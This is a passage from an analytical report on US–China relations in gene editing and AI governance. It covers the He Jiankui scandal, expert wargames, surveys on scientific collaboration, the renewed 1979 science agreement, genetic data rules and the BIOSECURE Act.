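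This is good evidence that people generalize from a foreign scandal to the technology as a whole, but the control group read about wheat while the others read about babies, so part of the effect may come from learning that scientists can edit human embryos at all, rather than from the scandal. Respondents answered within minutes of reading a story they knew to be hypothetical, and the study did not survey them again later. It also surveyed only Americans, so it can't show how Chinese people would respond to an American scandal. A smaller problem is that the text describes a sample of 1,075 people who passed attention checks, but the results table includes nearly 1,200, apparently including people the text excludes.

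Twitter posts about a real scandal are consistent with this. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt collected about 50,000 posts containing the word "CRISPR" from the months before and after November 26, 2018, when the world learned of the first gene-edited babies. Among English-language posts with any emotional wording, the average positive-sentiment score fell from 0.61 to 0.50, where 1 is entirely positive. Sentiment fell in every country with enough posts to analyze, but China, which blocks Twitter, was not among them. People who post about CRISPR are hardly typical of the public, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

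### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. His team recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and used CRISPR on their embryos to try to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein most HIV strains use to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing the sperm before fertilization, so the children ran the risks of editing for little medical benefit. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019.

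A journalist, not a regulator, broke the news. On November 25, 2018, *MIT Technology Review* reported He Jiankui's project after finding documents in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. He then announced the births in online videos and defended the work three days later at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong.

Scientists almost immediately condemned the experiment, and more than a hundred in China signed an open letter against it. One senior colleague accused He of "jeopardizing the entire field of genetic engineering". In 2019, prominent researchers from several countries called for a five-year global moratorium on pregnancies from edited eggs, sperm or embryos, though other leading scientists opposed it.

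Chinese state media at first praised the achievement, but the authorities soon ordered a halt, which Zakaria and colleagues describe as a temporary ban on all human gene editing. Investigators found that the team had forged its ethical approval. Prosecutors had no specific offense to use, so they charged He with practicing medicine illegally. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. Some Chinese gene-editing researchers worried that foreign condemnation would also hurt legitimate CRISPR work in China.

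International bodies responded with guidance. In 2020 a commission with members from ten countries concluded that germline editing was not ready for use in pregnancies. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published recommendations that set out basic ethical and safety protections and encouraged countries to bring their rules closer together. The International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines that year and listed pregnancies from edited embryos among the activities scientists should not currently undertake. This guidance does not bind governments, but it gives regulators in either country a standard they can adopt without appearing to copy a rival, and it gives scientific journals and funders a reason to reject work that ignores it.

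### Where the germline rules stand in 2026

China has changed its law more than the United States has since 2018. Implanting an edited embryo can now bring up to seven years in prison, and Order 818 has since added other penalties. The United States still relies on its budget rider, which predates the scandal. The scandal may have helped the rider survive. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it from a draft budget, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

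The commercial pressure is now more visible on the American side. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Innovation and Equity in an Age of Gene Editing* includes a December 2025 KQED item citing a Wall Street Journal report that start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area are working towards gene-edited babies. These start-ups could not lawfully begin a pregnancy in the United States unless the rider lapsed.

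A company that didn't want to wait could go abroad. An entrepreneur in this field told the writer Walter Isaacson that clinics did not have to be in the United States, and that people who could afford edited babies would be willing to travel. China would be a poor destination now that its courts can imprison the doctors, so a company would more likely choose a third country with no clear law. The United States and China could therefore agree completely on germline editing and still face a scandal over a procedure that neither had permitted. The WHO's guidance may help more than a treaty between the two, because it also addresses countries that have no rules yet.

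### How policy spreads

Zakaria and colleagues call it a "domino effect" when a discovery or policy in one country prompts others to act. Their clearest example is the response to the 2018 births.

The sequence of events in gene therapy was slower. The study lists a targeted cancer drug in the United States in 2001, British guidance on gene therapy trials in 2004, European guidance in 2007, and in 2012 both a faster American route for breakthrough drugs and Europe's first approved gene therapy. The order of these events is almost the only evidence that one influenced another. Regulators may well have learned from one another, but they were also facing the same new products at about the same time. Zakaria and colleagues concede that cause and effect are "nebulous" in parts of the CRISPR case, and the same caution applies to gene therapy.

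China's 2017 national AI plan prompted plans from the European Union in 2018, the United States in 2019 and Britain in 2021. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this wave more to geopolitics than to advances in the technology.

China's AI plan of July 2017 probably alarmed other governments, but it came after the Obama administration's strategic plan for AI research, published in October 2016, and Canada's national strategy, announced in March 2017. Beijing may have been responding to Washington as much as the reverse. Each government can sincerely believe that the other started the competition, which makes it harder for either to ease off first.

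News from a rival is also more likely to make a government cautious about gene editing and hasty about AI. After the births of gene-edited babies in 2018, a government that tightened its rules lost little, because others were tightening theirs too. An ambitious AI plan makes restraint look riskier to other countries, which may expect to fall behind if they don't respond.

### Has AI had a comparable shock?

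AI has had several shocks, but it is hard to find one that had the same effect as the He case. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 came closest in its effect on policy, though it was a commercial success rather than a scandal. The chatbot reached 100 million users in about two months, and governments that had mostly been funding AI began to consider how to regulate it. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon was followed by a brief dip in the stock market, but the episode soon passed.

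The best-known shock from China came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. People usually concluded from this rival's success that the United States should move faster, which was the opposite of the effect the gene-edited babies had.

One reason for the difference may be that scientists in many countries had already agreed that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. He Jiankui crossed that line and put particular children at risk. Harm from AI is often harder to trace to one decision, and the two countries agree on fewer limits for it. Rivalry could also change how people interpret an accident. Americans might treat a disaster at a Chinese AI company as proof that China is reckless, rather than as a warning about the technology.

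The survey experiment gives some reason to doubt that last possibility. Its American respondents could easily have blamed China alone, but they still lost confidence in American scientists. Similarly, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl affected public support for nuclear power in other countries for years. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt expect their argument to apply to AI too, but tested it only on gene editing.

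Arbitrage probably matters less for AI companies choosing between the United States and China. Export controls on chips and both governments' security concerns would make it hard for a leading American laboratory to move to Shenzhen to escape a safety law, although know-how still crosses the border through published research and open-weight models. The fear of arbitrage has more influence than actual moves. Companies do not have to leave to warn that strict rules will give China the lead, an argument that Abiri criticizes as the "Regulation Sacrifice".

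### Are differing ethics a real barrier?

The evidence is weak that the gene-edited babies announced in 2018 resulted from a difference in values between a cautious West and a permissive China. He Jiankui, the scientist responsible, had trained at Rice University and Stanford. Some American scientists knew of his plans but did not make them public, and Rice investigated the role of his former doctoral adviser. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt's scale places the United States close to China, and one biotechnology expert they interviewed called American regulation of gene editing "the Wild West".

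People within each country also disagree. Morrison and de Saille (2019), in *CRISPR in context*, observe that most commentators condemned He but disagreed about whether germline editing could ever be acceptable. The dispute over a moratorium was largely among scientists who published in the same journals and attended the same conferences. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt write that geopolitical rivalry has not hampered attempts to set global rules on gene editing as it has in other areas.

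Many of the differences between the two countries concern enforcement and ambition more than moral belief. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt attribute China's permissive rules partly to pressure to overtake Western countries and partly to resistance to international standards in biotechnology. Forged approvals and hidden deaths break China's own rules, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese people or officials think is right. American regulators still have good reason to be wary, because a shared standard does little if hospitals can ignore it. Better evidence of compliance would address that concern, and it is easier to negotiate than a change in values.

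Ethical differences matter more in AI. Many Americans would see it as censorship or repression if a common rule were based on China's reviews of public AI services or its use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. The two governments are therefore unlikely to agree on what a chatbot may say about politics, but they could still agree that it should not help anyone make a biological weapon. Rivalry makes the barrier seem larger than it is when people take a dispute about free speech as proof that the two countries can't share a safety rule.

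## What did experts do when they played the two governments?

Models of racing and restraint show which choices would pay off, but not how officials would react on reading a rival's plans. Researchers sometimes explore this with a seminar game, in which experts play governments and propose policies. Zakaria and colleagues ran one on July 5, 2023, as part of their study.

### How the game worked

Thirteen experts on machine learning and bioengineering from government, universities, industry and RAND met online for three hours. The organizers divided them into teams of four or five to play the United States, China and Europe, with one team representing both the European Union and Britain.

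The teams planned for three imagined versions of 2045. To create these, the researchers listed 58 factors that could shape the two technologies, such as the pace of innovation, chose the seven they thought most important, and combined them in different ways:

- In "Unrestrained innovation", governments and technology giants compete under loose domestic rules and no international agreements, and several countries have developed new biological weapons.
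- In "Innovation lags behind demand", countries have agreed to limit military biotechnology but cooperate on little else, and progress is too slow to feed the regions that need better crops most.
- In "Innovation goes underground", an epidemic caused by a laboratory leak in 2028 has helped persuade the major powers to regulate both technologies strictly, but a black market has grown up in response.

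The teams did not know which of the three futures would come about. In the first round, they had 45 minutes to write three to five policies that a government could adopt in 2023 and that would help in all three futures. They then read each other's lists and had 35 minutes to revise their own and add at most two policies.

The choice of scenarios may have influenced the results. The only scenario with broad international regulation also had a booming black market, so no team planned for a world in which strict rules worked.

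### The first round

The US team assumed that nobody could prevent every harmful use of biotechnology. It therefore wanted to regulate end products more than the research behind them, and to build strong defenses. Its first policy was to develop the ability to produce vaccines or treatments on demand against any new biological threat. It also proposed mandatory synthesis screening, large datasets linking genes to traits, and research to raise everyone to the same standard of health. One of its policies would regulate how scientists design and publish their studies, which fits poorly with the focus on end products.

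The US team also argued that Washington should stop relying on export controls, because they push other countries to build their own markets to avoid being left behind. But the team still saw a possible role for such controls in its notes on synthesis screening.

The China team tied both technologies to economic growth, with a target of 5% a year. It wanted to combine China's huge data holdings with patent law and export controls to gain an advantage over the United States and Europe. It expected foreign companies to come to China for data they couldn't get elsewhere because of privacy laws. The team also wanted Chinese products to meet international standards so they would sell abroad. Its main security proposal was a ban on weapons that target genetic traits. It thought such weapons would be especially dangerous to China.

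The Europe team was the most cautious. It wanted to limit human gene editing to preventing and treating disease, and to exclude germline editing for now. New uses would need public debate, clinical trials and an ethical review. The team also called for stronger biosecurity and for poorer countries to share in the benefits. It doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention worked well in practice, because its broad ban is hard to turn into specific rules. It put more hope in technical standards and non-binding norms.

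### The second round

After reading the other lists, the US team said it would not change course much. But it was worried by the China team's plans to acquire genetic data, so it decided to limit one-way data flows to China and restrict Beijing's access to American and allied organizations.

In the same round, the US team proposed working with China against terrorists, cults and other non-state groups that might misuse biology. "China, North Korea, and Iran also do not want to die of bioweapons," one participant said. The team suggested that governments contribute biosecurity practices, standards and exercises to a shared knowledge bank.

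The China team became more ambitious. It extended its research spending to factories and supply chains so that other countries would depend on China, and set a new goal of dominating the supply chains for AI and biotechnology. That goal would require China to make its own chips for training language models. The US team had predicted this reaction to export controls, but Washington had already restricted chip sales in 2022, so the players may have been describing current events. The China team's other new policy was to use gene editing in farming, because it thought climate change threatened the food supply and therefore the stability of the regime.

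The Europe team complained that the other teams had paid too little attention to catastrophic biological threats and to fairness. It doubted that international cooperation would work, noting that even the European Union struggles to get its members to apply shared rules. It kept its original policies and added two, including closer cooperation on protecting intellectual property.

The US and China teams therefore competed over data and supply chains, where one country's gain can be the other's loss, while the US team sought cooperation against a threat to both. This fits the idea that the two governments are in several games at once. But the evidence for cooperation comes only from the US team, which proposed the knowledge bank in the final round, when the China team had no turn left to accept or reject it. The teams also never negotiated an agreement, and their choices had no consequences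 within the game.

### Who was speaking for Beijing?

Zakaria and colleagues do not give the players' names or nationalities, and acknowledge that the group's geographical coverage was limited. The game began at 11 a.m. on the American East Coast and ran from 11 p.m. to about 2 a.m. in Beijing, so few, if any, of the players are likely to have joined from China.

The China team's policies are therefore best read as what a few experts, probably mostly Western, expected from Beijing. These experts may have underestimated China's interest in safety. The team gave little thought to defense against biological threats, but the study's timeline shows that China had a Biosecurity Law by 2021. Real officials might also have been more suspicious of an American offer than the players were.

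Even with Chinese officials on the China team, a single game with four or five people on each side would be weak evidence of what a government would do. Another group might have made different choices, and one forceful player can sway a small team. These problems are common. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticizes most of the supposedly analytic wargames it reviews for failing to measure statistical significance, account for bias or run enough control games.

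The same article argues that a game played only once or twice can still show how and why players reach their decisions. The 2023 game is most useful for its players' reasoning. The US team restricted data because it thought China was collecting it for advantage, and offered to cooperate on biosecurity because it thought China had the same fear. Both beliefs can be checked against what Chinese officials say and do.

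### A shared knowledge bank

Zakaria and colleagues adopted the US team's knowledge bank as one of their recommendations. They modeled it on Interpol, through which police forces share intelligence, and GISAID, a database where laboratories share the genetic sequences of flu and other viruses. Access controls would keep the bank's contents from people who might misuse them.

The proposal has a good chance of appealing to both governments because each is safer if the other's laboratories are secure. It is also compatible with the US team's limits on genetic data, since the bank would hold safety practices and standards.

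Getting governments to contribute anything valuable is the harder problem. A government could read what others had deposited and give little in return. It might also worry that a detailed account of its defenses would reveal their weaknesses. Allowing only contributors to use the bank would reduce free-riding but could make the worry about exposing weaknesses worse. The bank would probably have to start with less sensitive material, such as training guides and lessons from exercises.

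GISAID, a shared database, offers some encouragement. In January 2020, Chinese scientists used it to share early genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19. But in 2023, genetic data from a market in Wuhan appeared there and then became unavailable after foreign researchers noticed it. A shared database makes it easier to release data, but contributors can still withhold or remove it.

### What can international brokers do?

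Zakaria and colleagues put much of their hope for cooperation in international brokers such as the WHO. Scientists often need rules before governments are ready to write them, and a broker can bring together researchers, ethicists and officials from many countries. Its staff don't face elections, so they can spend more time on long-term effects.

Brokers have been active in AI as well as gene editing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published AI principles in 2019, and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research has worked on autonomous weapons. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, named its guidelines on AI in education the Beijing Consensus.

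However, Zakaria and colleagues admit that these organizations "were not able to influence national policy explicitly". Participants in the game made the same criticism, saying that international bodies needed more direct influence and better incentives to offer. This greatly weakens the study's claim that brokers have a history of setting policy where none existed. Scientists may follow a broker's guidelines for years without any government changing its law.

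The study proposes giving brokers a stronger mandate to influence national policy. But that mandate would have to come from governments, including the ones that now ignore the brokers. Two of the researchers acknowledge much of this problem in RAND's *Nations Must Collaborate on AI and Biotech—or Be Left Behind* (2023), writing that international bodies have influence only if countries want them to.

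Brokers also need both countries to take part. China does not belong to the OECD, and in 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the WHO and UNESCO. A scientific society is less exposed to this problem because researchers can join it whatever their governments decide.

The OECD's AI principles show how a broker can sometimes get around this problem. In 2019 the G20, whose members include the United States and China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text. Both governments thus accepted the same words, although only the United States belonged to the OECD. The principles were general and non-binding, which made them easier to accept but limited their effect.

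### Would the other recommendations move a government?

The study also recommends publicizing who has a stake in each technology, encouraging scientists to speak to the public, and developing international standards. It is written for international organizations and policymakers in the United States and Europe and doesn't address Beijing directly. Its advice therefore needs to influence the Chinese government even if that government never reads the study.

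Publishing a list of who has a stake would help officials, companies and scientists find the right people in the other country. This is easy to do and could matter in an emergency. For example, a well-known contact might have given the American scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans somewhere to take their concerns. But a list would do little to persuade an unwilling government to talk.

The argument for having scientists address the public is that public opinion affects which technologies a country accepts. The researchers point to a public dialogue on embryo editing that the University of Cambridge commissioned in Britain, where participants learned about the science and then discussed what should be allowed. Such discussions can give politicians a reason to act, especially in a democracy, but they don't necessarily bring countries closer together. The study's main example of public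 influence is the European Union's strict law on genetically modified crops, which moved Europe away from the United States.

International standards are the most promising of these proposals because a government can benefit from them without trusting its rival. A company that meets a common standard can sell in more countries, which is why the China team wanted to follow international standards. Governments would be most likely to respond if major markets required compliance. But product standards don't cover military work or research that a company keeps to itself, and each country may try to shape a standard to favor its own companies.

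Another recommendation could make cooperation harder. Zakaria and colleagues want governments to control access to the data behind both technologies, because both depend on data, which changes more slowly than hardware or software. They also call for global transparency about data. In the game, however, the China team treated data as a source of advantage, and the US team responded by restricting it. Unless the two governments agree on which data is dangerous, each could cite safety as a reason to withhold valuable data from the other.

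### Later games about AI

RAND has since run many more games about AI. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, players face a crisis involving AGI and decide what to recommend to the US president, in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. Girven, writing in the newsletter of the RAND center that runs the series, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year. They totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, which implies about 13 players per run, as many as in the whole 2023 game. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

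Predd and colleagues reported on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots in October 2025. Players first learned from US intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American AI company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted government support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasized the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The simple game-theory model would predict this, since a greater shared danger makes restraint more attractive. But concern about safety may not have caused the choice, because people who already favored diplomacy may have been more inclined to stress the dangers.

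Players' beliefs about the value of being first also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI companies but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players often supported more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They had to decide whether to believe the claims about China's schedule and the American company's breakthrough, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

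Two Moonshots had more runs than the 2023 game but covered only the American side of the rivalry. The script fixed China's program, so no team could make Beijing slow down, offer talks or explain itself. The exercise can therefore show how Americans might disagree about a Chinese AI program, but not whether China would respond to an offer of restraint.

A later exercise in the series returned to biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a global pandemic. The pandemic is much closer to the shared threat that prompted the US team's offer in 2023, but the question was still how the United States should respond.

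Girven writes that foreign counterparts could use the exercises too. If Chinese experts played the same crises from Beijing's side, and each team had time to answer the other's offers, the games would provide much better evidence about whether the two governments might cooperate.

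## How has distrust changed joint research and the biotechnology trade?

The American team in the 2023 game wanted both to restrict China's access to genetic data and to cooperate on biosecurity. Two much larger experiments have since measured this mix of suspicion and interest among Americans who influence government research funding.

### How much does a Chinese partner count against a project?

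Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, surveyed 1,249 members of the American foreign policy community and 7,154 working scientists. Each respondent read about a hypothetical project that had applied to the US National Science Foundation for funding. They were told that the work was unclassified, needed no export license and had passed peer review. The researchers randomly varied the country of the American team's partner (Germany or China) and the project's field (batteries, biotechnology, robotics or environmental science). Respondents could fund the project, fund it with extra conditions, or refuse.

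| Who judged, and where the partner was | Fund | Fund with conditions | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy community, Germany | 68.2% | 29.6% | 2.3% |
| Policy community, China | 27.6% | 59.8% | 12.6% |
| Scientists, Germany | 47.5% | 50.9% | 1.9% |
| Scientists, China | 29.7% | 65.8% | 4.5% |

Changing the partner country from Germany to China cut unconditional support by about 41 points in the policy community and 18 points among scientists. Most of that support became conditional. About 95% of the scientists and 87% of the policy community would still have funded the project with China in some form.

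Among scientists who judged a Chinese project, 53% required a partner with no military ties and 49% required that the research have no use in surveillance. About 35% set such conditions for a German partner. Scientists were also more likely to require a Chinese project than a German one to serve a global good, such as curing cancer, though that requirement has little to do with security.

Hardly anything reduced the penalty. It was slightly smaller in environmental science, where 39% of the policy community supported the Chinese project unconditionally, compared with 76% for the German one. The penalty also applied in biotechnology. The gap was much the same whether or not scientists had worked with colleagues in China, and it persisted among Asian scientists, so unfamiliarity and ethnic prejudice are unlikely to be the main causes.

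The headline figure may understate officials' wariness. Of the 1,249 people in the policy sample, 768 were academics and only 254 had worked in government. Furnas and colleagues found that 34% of the academics would fund the Chinese project unconditionally, compared with 16% of the current and former officials.

The figures are approximate for several reasons. Only about 4.5% of the invited scientists responded. Weighting corrected for their seniority and field, but not for any greater tendency to reply among people with strong views on China. Germany is a close US ally, so a partner in India or Brazil might have faced some of the same penalty. The survey also opened by mentioning concerns about foreign influence. Furnas and colleagues argue that this can't explain the gap because every respondent read it, but it probably brought China to mind more readily than Germany, which may have widened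 the gap.

The large conditional vote still suggests that many Americans would accept joint work with safeguards, which is encouraging for cooperation. But the experiments never varied the safeguards, so they can't show whether a Chinese laboratory that proved it had no military ties would get the same support as a German one that offered no such proof.

### Fewer joint papers, except in some of biology

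Papers written jointly by American and Chinese scientists fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022, according to National Science Foundation figures cited in Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Quincy Institute, 2025). Between 2017 and 2024, American papers with European Union partners rose by 21% and those with Indian partners nearly doubled, so American scientists weren't simply withdrawing from foreign work.

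Joint US–China research has declined in AI but grown in genetics. Over a decade, joint papers on advanced uses of neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern AI, fell by 54%, while joint papers on links between genes and disease rose by 78%. Simon and Wagner attribute the contrast largely to security concerns. This is plausible, but joint work also declined on topics with little military value. It fell by 46% on both urban transport and one method of water treatment.

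American policy explains part of the decline. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that often pursued academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties rather than for stealing anything. The department ended it in 2022, but many scientists of Chinese descent remained afraid to collaborate. A 2020 order also barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that serve the military.

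China's own choices also affect joint research. Its government has spent two decades trying to depend less on foreign technology, and its scientists can now do more without foreign help. The share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from more than 35% in 2000 to less than 18% in 2023. By 2019, Chinese researchers were saying in surveys that they hesitated to propose projects with American partners because they feared that colleagues would question their loyalty or officials would delay the work.

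Each government sees the other's precautions as evidence of hostility. American restrictions convince Beijing that Washington wants to hold China back, and Beijing's drive for self-reliance convinces Washington that China is preparing for conflict. This resembles a stag hunt, a game in which both players gain most by cooperating, but each stops cooperating if it expects the other to do so.

### What does each side gain from working together?

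Joint medical research works well because Chinese hospitals offer very large groups of patients and American laboratories have long been strong in genetic analysis and trial design. Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, report in *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* (CSIS, 2025) that one joint study helped to prevent millions of birth defects and that joint monitoring of influenza improved the seasonal vaccine. Both countries kept these benefits, as did other countries that had contributed nothing.

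China has gained training, prestige and access to new methods from scientific cooperation with the United States. The United States has gained talent, since many Chinese students stayed to work in its laboratories and companies. American scientists also learn what their Chinese colleagues can do, which is more valuable now that China publishes more research than any other country. Simon and Wagner argue that if the United States were cut off from Chinese laboratories, a breakthrough there could surprise it, while China could still read American papers.

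China's scientific progress has strengthened both that argument and the opposing one, since a partner at the frontier has more to teach but is a more serious rival. It also weakens American bargaining power, because a threat to end joint projects matters less to a country that no longer needs them. Simon and Wagner note that China's scientific output kept rising as collaboration fell.

### The 1979 science agreement

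The two governments have had a formal framework for this work since January 31, 1979, when Deng Xiaoping and President Carter signed a science and technology agreement. It was one of the governments' first agreements after they established diplomatic relations. It provides no money for research, but it sets common terms for projects between government agencies and has long been a sign to universities that both governments approve of joint work.

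The agreement came up for renewal in August 2023, and the two governments twice extended it for six months while they negotiated. It lapsed in August 2024, and they signed a new version on December 13, 2024. The new version runs for five years from the date of the lapse, until August 2029, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

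The new version of the agreement is much narrower. It covers only basic research and excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies, according to a State Department announcement reported in McKenzie's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The White House's 2024 list of such technologies includes AI and biotechnology. If officials follow that list, the agreement can support basic genetics but will help little with the two technologies that most need common rules.

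The United States also obtained promises on two old complaints. Neither government should arbitrarily detain visiting researchers or stop them from leaving, and an annex requires each to share data from joint projects on reciprocal terms. These promises could make fieldwork in China easier, but the agreement now applies only to work between government agencies, and universities do most of the joint research.

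Experts disagree about how much the agreement is worth. Simon and Wagner see it as a model for safer cooperation, citing its commitment to set up a binding way of settling disputes. The lawyer Mark Cohen, in China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), calls it "a narrow and weak bridge", though better than nothing. He found that the Chinese text translates "regulation" with a word for a lower-ranking kind of rule, which he fears could let a ministry override the promise to share inventions fairly. Cohen also points out that the agreement ranks below China's own laws, so even a binding dispute procedure might have little force.

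American politics also threatens cooperation. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, condemned the agreement's renewal as an attempt to tie the next administration's hands. The Trump administration has left the agreement in place, but Seligsohn and Kennedy wrote in 2025 that cooperation between government agencies remained highly constrained and was unlikely to recover soon.

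Funding rules probably affect scientists more than the agreement does. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped American grant holders from passing grant money to partners in any foreign country. The Energy Department bars the researchers it funds from working with a growing number of Chinese institutions. In July 2026 the Pentagon published a list of 130 foreign institutions that it accuses of problematic activities, 88 of them Chinese. According to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), the additions included two of China's best-known universities, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of turning research into a weapon and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

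Peng reports in *Science in the crosshairs* (2026) that members of Congress were discussing a ban on using federal research money for work with certain Chinese entities. Such a ban would rule out the conditional approval that most people chose in the experiments.

### Who may hold genetic data?

Joint genetics research is also subject to laws on data, which both governments now treat as a strategic resource. A large collection of genomes can help a company find drug targets or train a machine learning model. It can also reveal sensitive facts about people and their relatives, who cannot change their genomes after a leak.

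Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from giving China, or companies under its control, access to genomic data on more than 100 people in the United States. The rule also covers samples that could yield such data, and it applies even if people's names are removed. It exempts some federally funded research and some clinical trials. Also in April 2025, the National Institutes of Health closed its restricted databases to institutions in China. In June 2025, the FDA halted new trials that would send Americans' living cells to China for genetic engineering and then return them to patients.

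China's controls are older. In the 1990s, a project linked to Harvard collected blood from villagers in the poor province of Anhui, and US officials later criticized how the project had protected the villagers. Many Chinese scientists feared that foreigners would profit from the country's genes while China gained little. The government introduced its first national controls in 1998.

The Biosecurity Law, which took effect in 2021, bars foreign organizations from collecting or storing Chinese human genetic resources in China, or sending them abroad. These resources include samples such as blood and tissue, and the data derived from them. A foreign company needs a Chinese partner, which must take a real part in the research and share the benefits. Rules from 2023 added a security review before anyone can give foreigners genome sequences from more than 500 people.

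China's system allows joint projects under state supervision and tries to secure a share of the results, while the American rule is closer to a ban aimed at particular countries. Each government can still cite the other's restrictions to justify its own, and a scientist who wants to compare patients in Boston and Shanghai has to comply with both sets of rules.

The Chinese sequencing company BGI has had trouble with both governments. American officials suspect that it could pass foreigners' data to Beijing. In 2018, Chinese officials disclosed that they had penalized a BGI subsidiary for sending Chinese genetic data abroad without permission during a project with Oxford University.

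The two governments may be able to reach a limited agreement on data. Both want to know who holds their citizens' data and to stop companies from moving it secretly. They could recognize secure facilities where approved scientists analyze the data without copying it, or each side could run the same analysis at home and share only the results. Either arrangement would reduce how much data each side has to hand over, though it would not settle who profits from the data.

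### Suspicions about military biotechnology

American concern about Chinese biotechnology extends beyond privacy to military use. Chinese policy encourages civilian research to serve the armed forces, and military institutes do advanced work in medicine and genetics. A 2017 textbook from China's National Defense University treated biology as a new field of military struggle and mentioned attacks aimed at the genes of particular ethnic groups. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing their use of biotechnology for military purposes.

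Reuters reported in 2021 that BGI had worked with Chinese military hospitals on a prenatal test that women in dozens of countries had taken. BGI replied that it had never given the test's data to Chinese authorities for national security purposes. Reuters found no evidence that the company had broken its privacy agreements with patients.

This evidence justifies caution, but it falls well short of proving that China has a weapons program. A textbook passage may describe what its authors fear others will do. Chinese military hospitals also treat many civilians, so a joint paper with one of them may report ordinary medical research. In late 2020 the US director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, wrote that China had tested ways of biologically enhancing its soldiers, but he published no evidence. In its 2024 arms control report, the State Department raised concerns about research at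 Chinese military institutes and said it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated a past biological weapons program.

China denies having such a program and has similar suspicions. In 2023 its Ministry of State Security warned that foreign powers could use genetic data to develop weapons against a particular race. The China team in the 2023 game expected Beijing to worry about this. The fear gives each government a reason to keep its citizens' genetic data inside the country, whether or not such weapons are feasible.

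The American and Chinese militaries are both interested in biology, and the Pentagon funds gene-editing research, including ways to prevent or reverse unwanted edits. Outsiders find it hard to tell defensive work from offensive work in either country, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check. Suspicions can therefore last for decades without anyone proving or disproving them.

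### The fear of falling behind, and the BIOSECURE Act

US officials also fear depending on China for medicine. In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology told Congress that China was quickly moving toward dominance in the field and that the United States had about three years to respond. It asked for at least $15 billion over five years. The commission thinks a country that falls behind in biotechnology may never catch up. However, American companies can still license Chinese drugs and sell them in the United States.

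The best-known American response is the BIOSECURE Act, which changed a great deal before it became law. The early bills of 2024 named BGI and WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug companies worldwide. The House passed a version 306 to 81 that September, but the Senate did not take it up. Congress then included a revised version in the annual defense law, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025.

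The final text covers biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies but names none itself. It also requires the White House budget office to list other biotechnology companies that a foreign adversary controls and that endanger national security. The office had a year to publish its list. Federal agencies will then be barred from buying biotechnology equipment or services from listed companies, and from paying contractors or grant holders who use them for government work.

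The act limits the use of federal money but does not ban trade, so a private company can still hire a listed manufacturer for work that involves no federal contract or grant. A listed company can contest its listing. The main restriction cannot take effect until new procurement rules are in place, which could take until 2028, and companies then get five years to finish existing contracts. This gives drug companies time to find other suppliers, which was one of their main requests.

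Other proposals have followed. *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (Bergeson, 2026) describes three bills on Chinese dual-use technology that Representative Sheri Biggs introduced in October 2026. Moolenaar's committee, the Select Committee on the CCP, published a biotechnology report in November, and its press release *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026) advertises support from private companies. The press release is a poor guide to opinion across the industry, but some American companies have reason to want restrictions because they compete with Chinese companies for investors and buyers.

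### Why do drug companies keep buying from China?

Other American companies have strong reasons to keep trading. Chinese companies can often bring a new drug to its first human trials faster and more cheaply, partly because of investigator-initiated trials. A large American company can then buy the right to develop and sell the drug outside China. In 2025, Pfizer agreed to pay the Chinese company 3SBio $1.25 billion up front for an experimental cancer drug, with further payments that could bring the total to about $6 billion.

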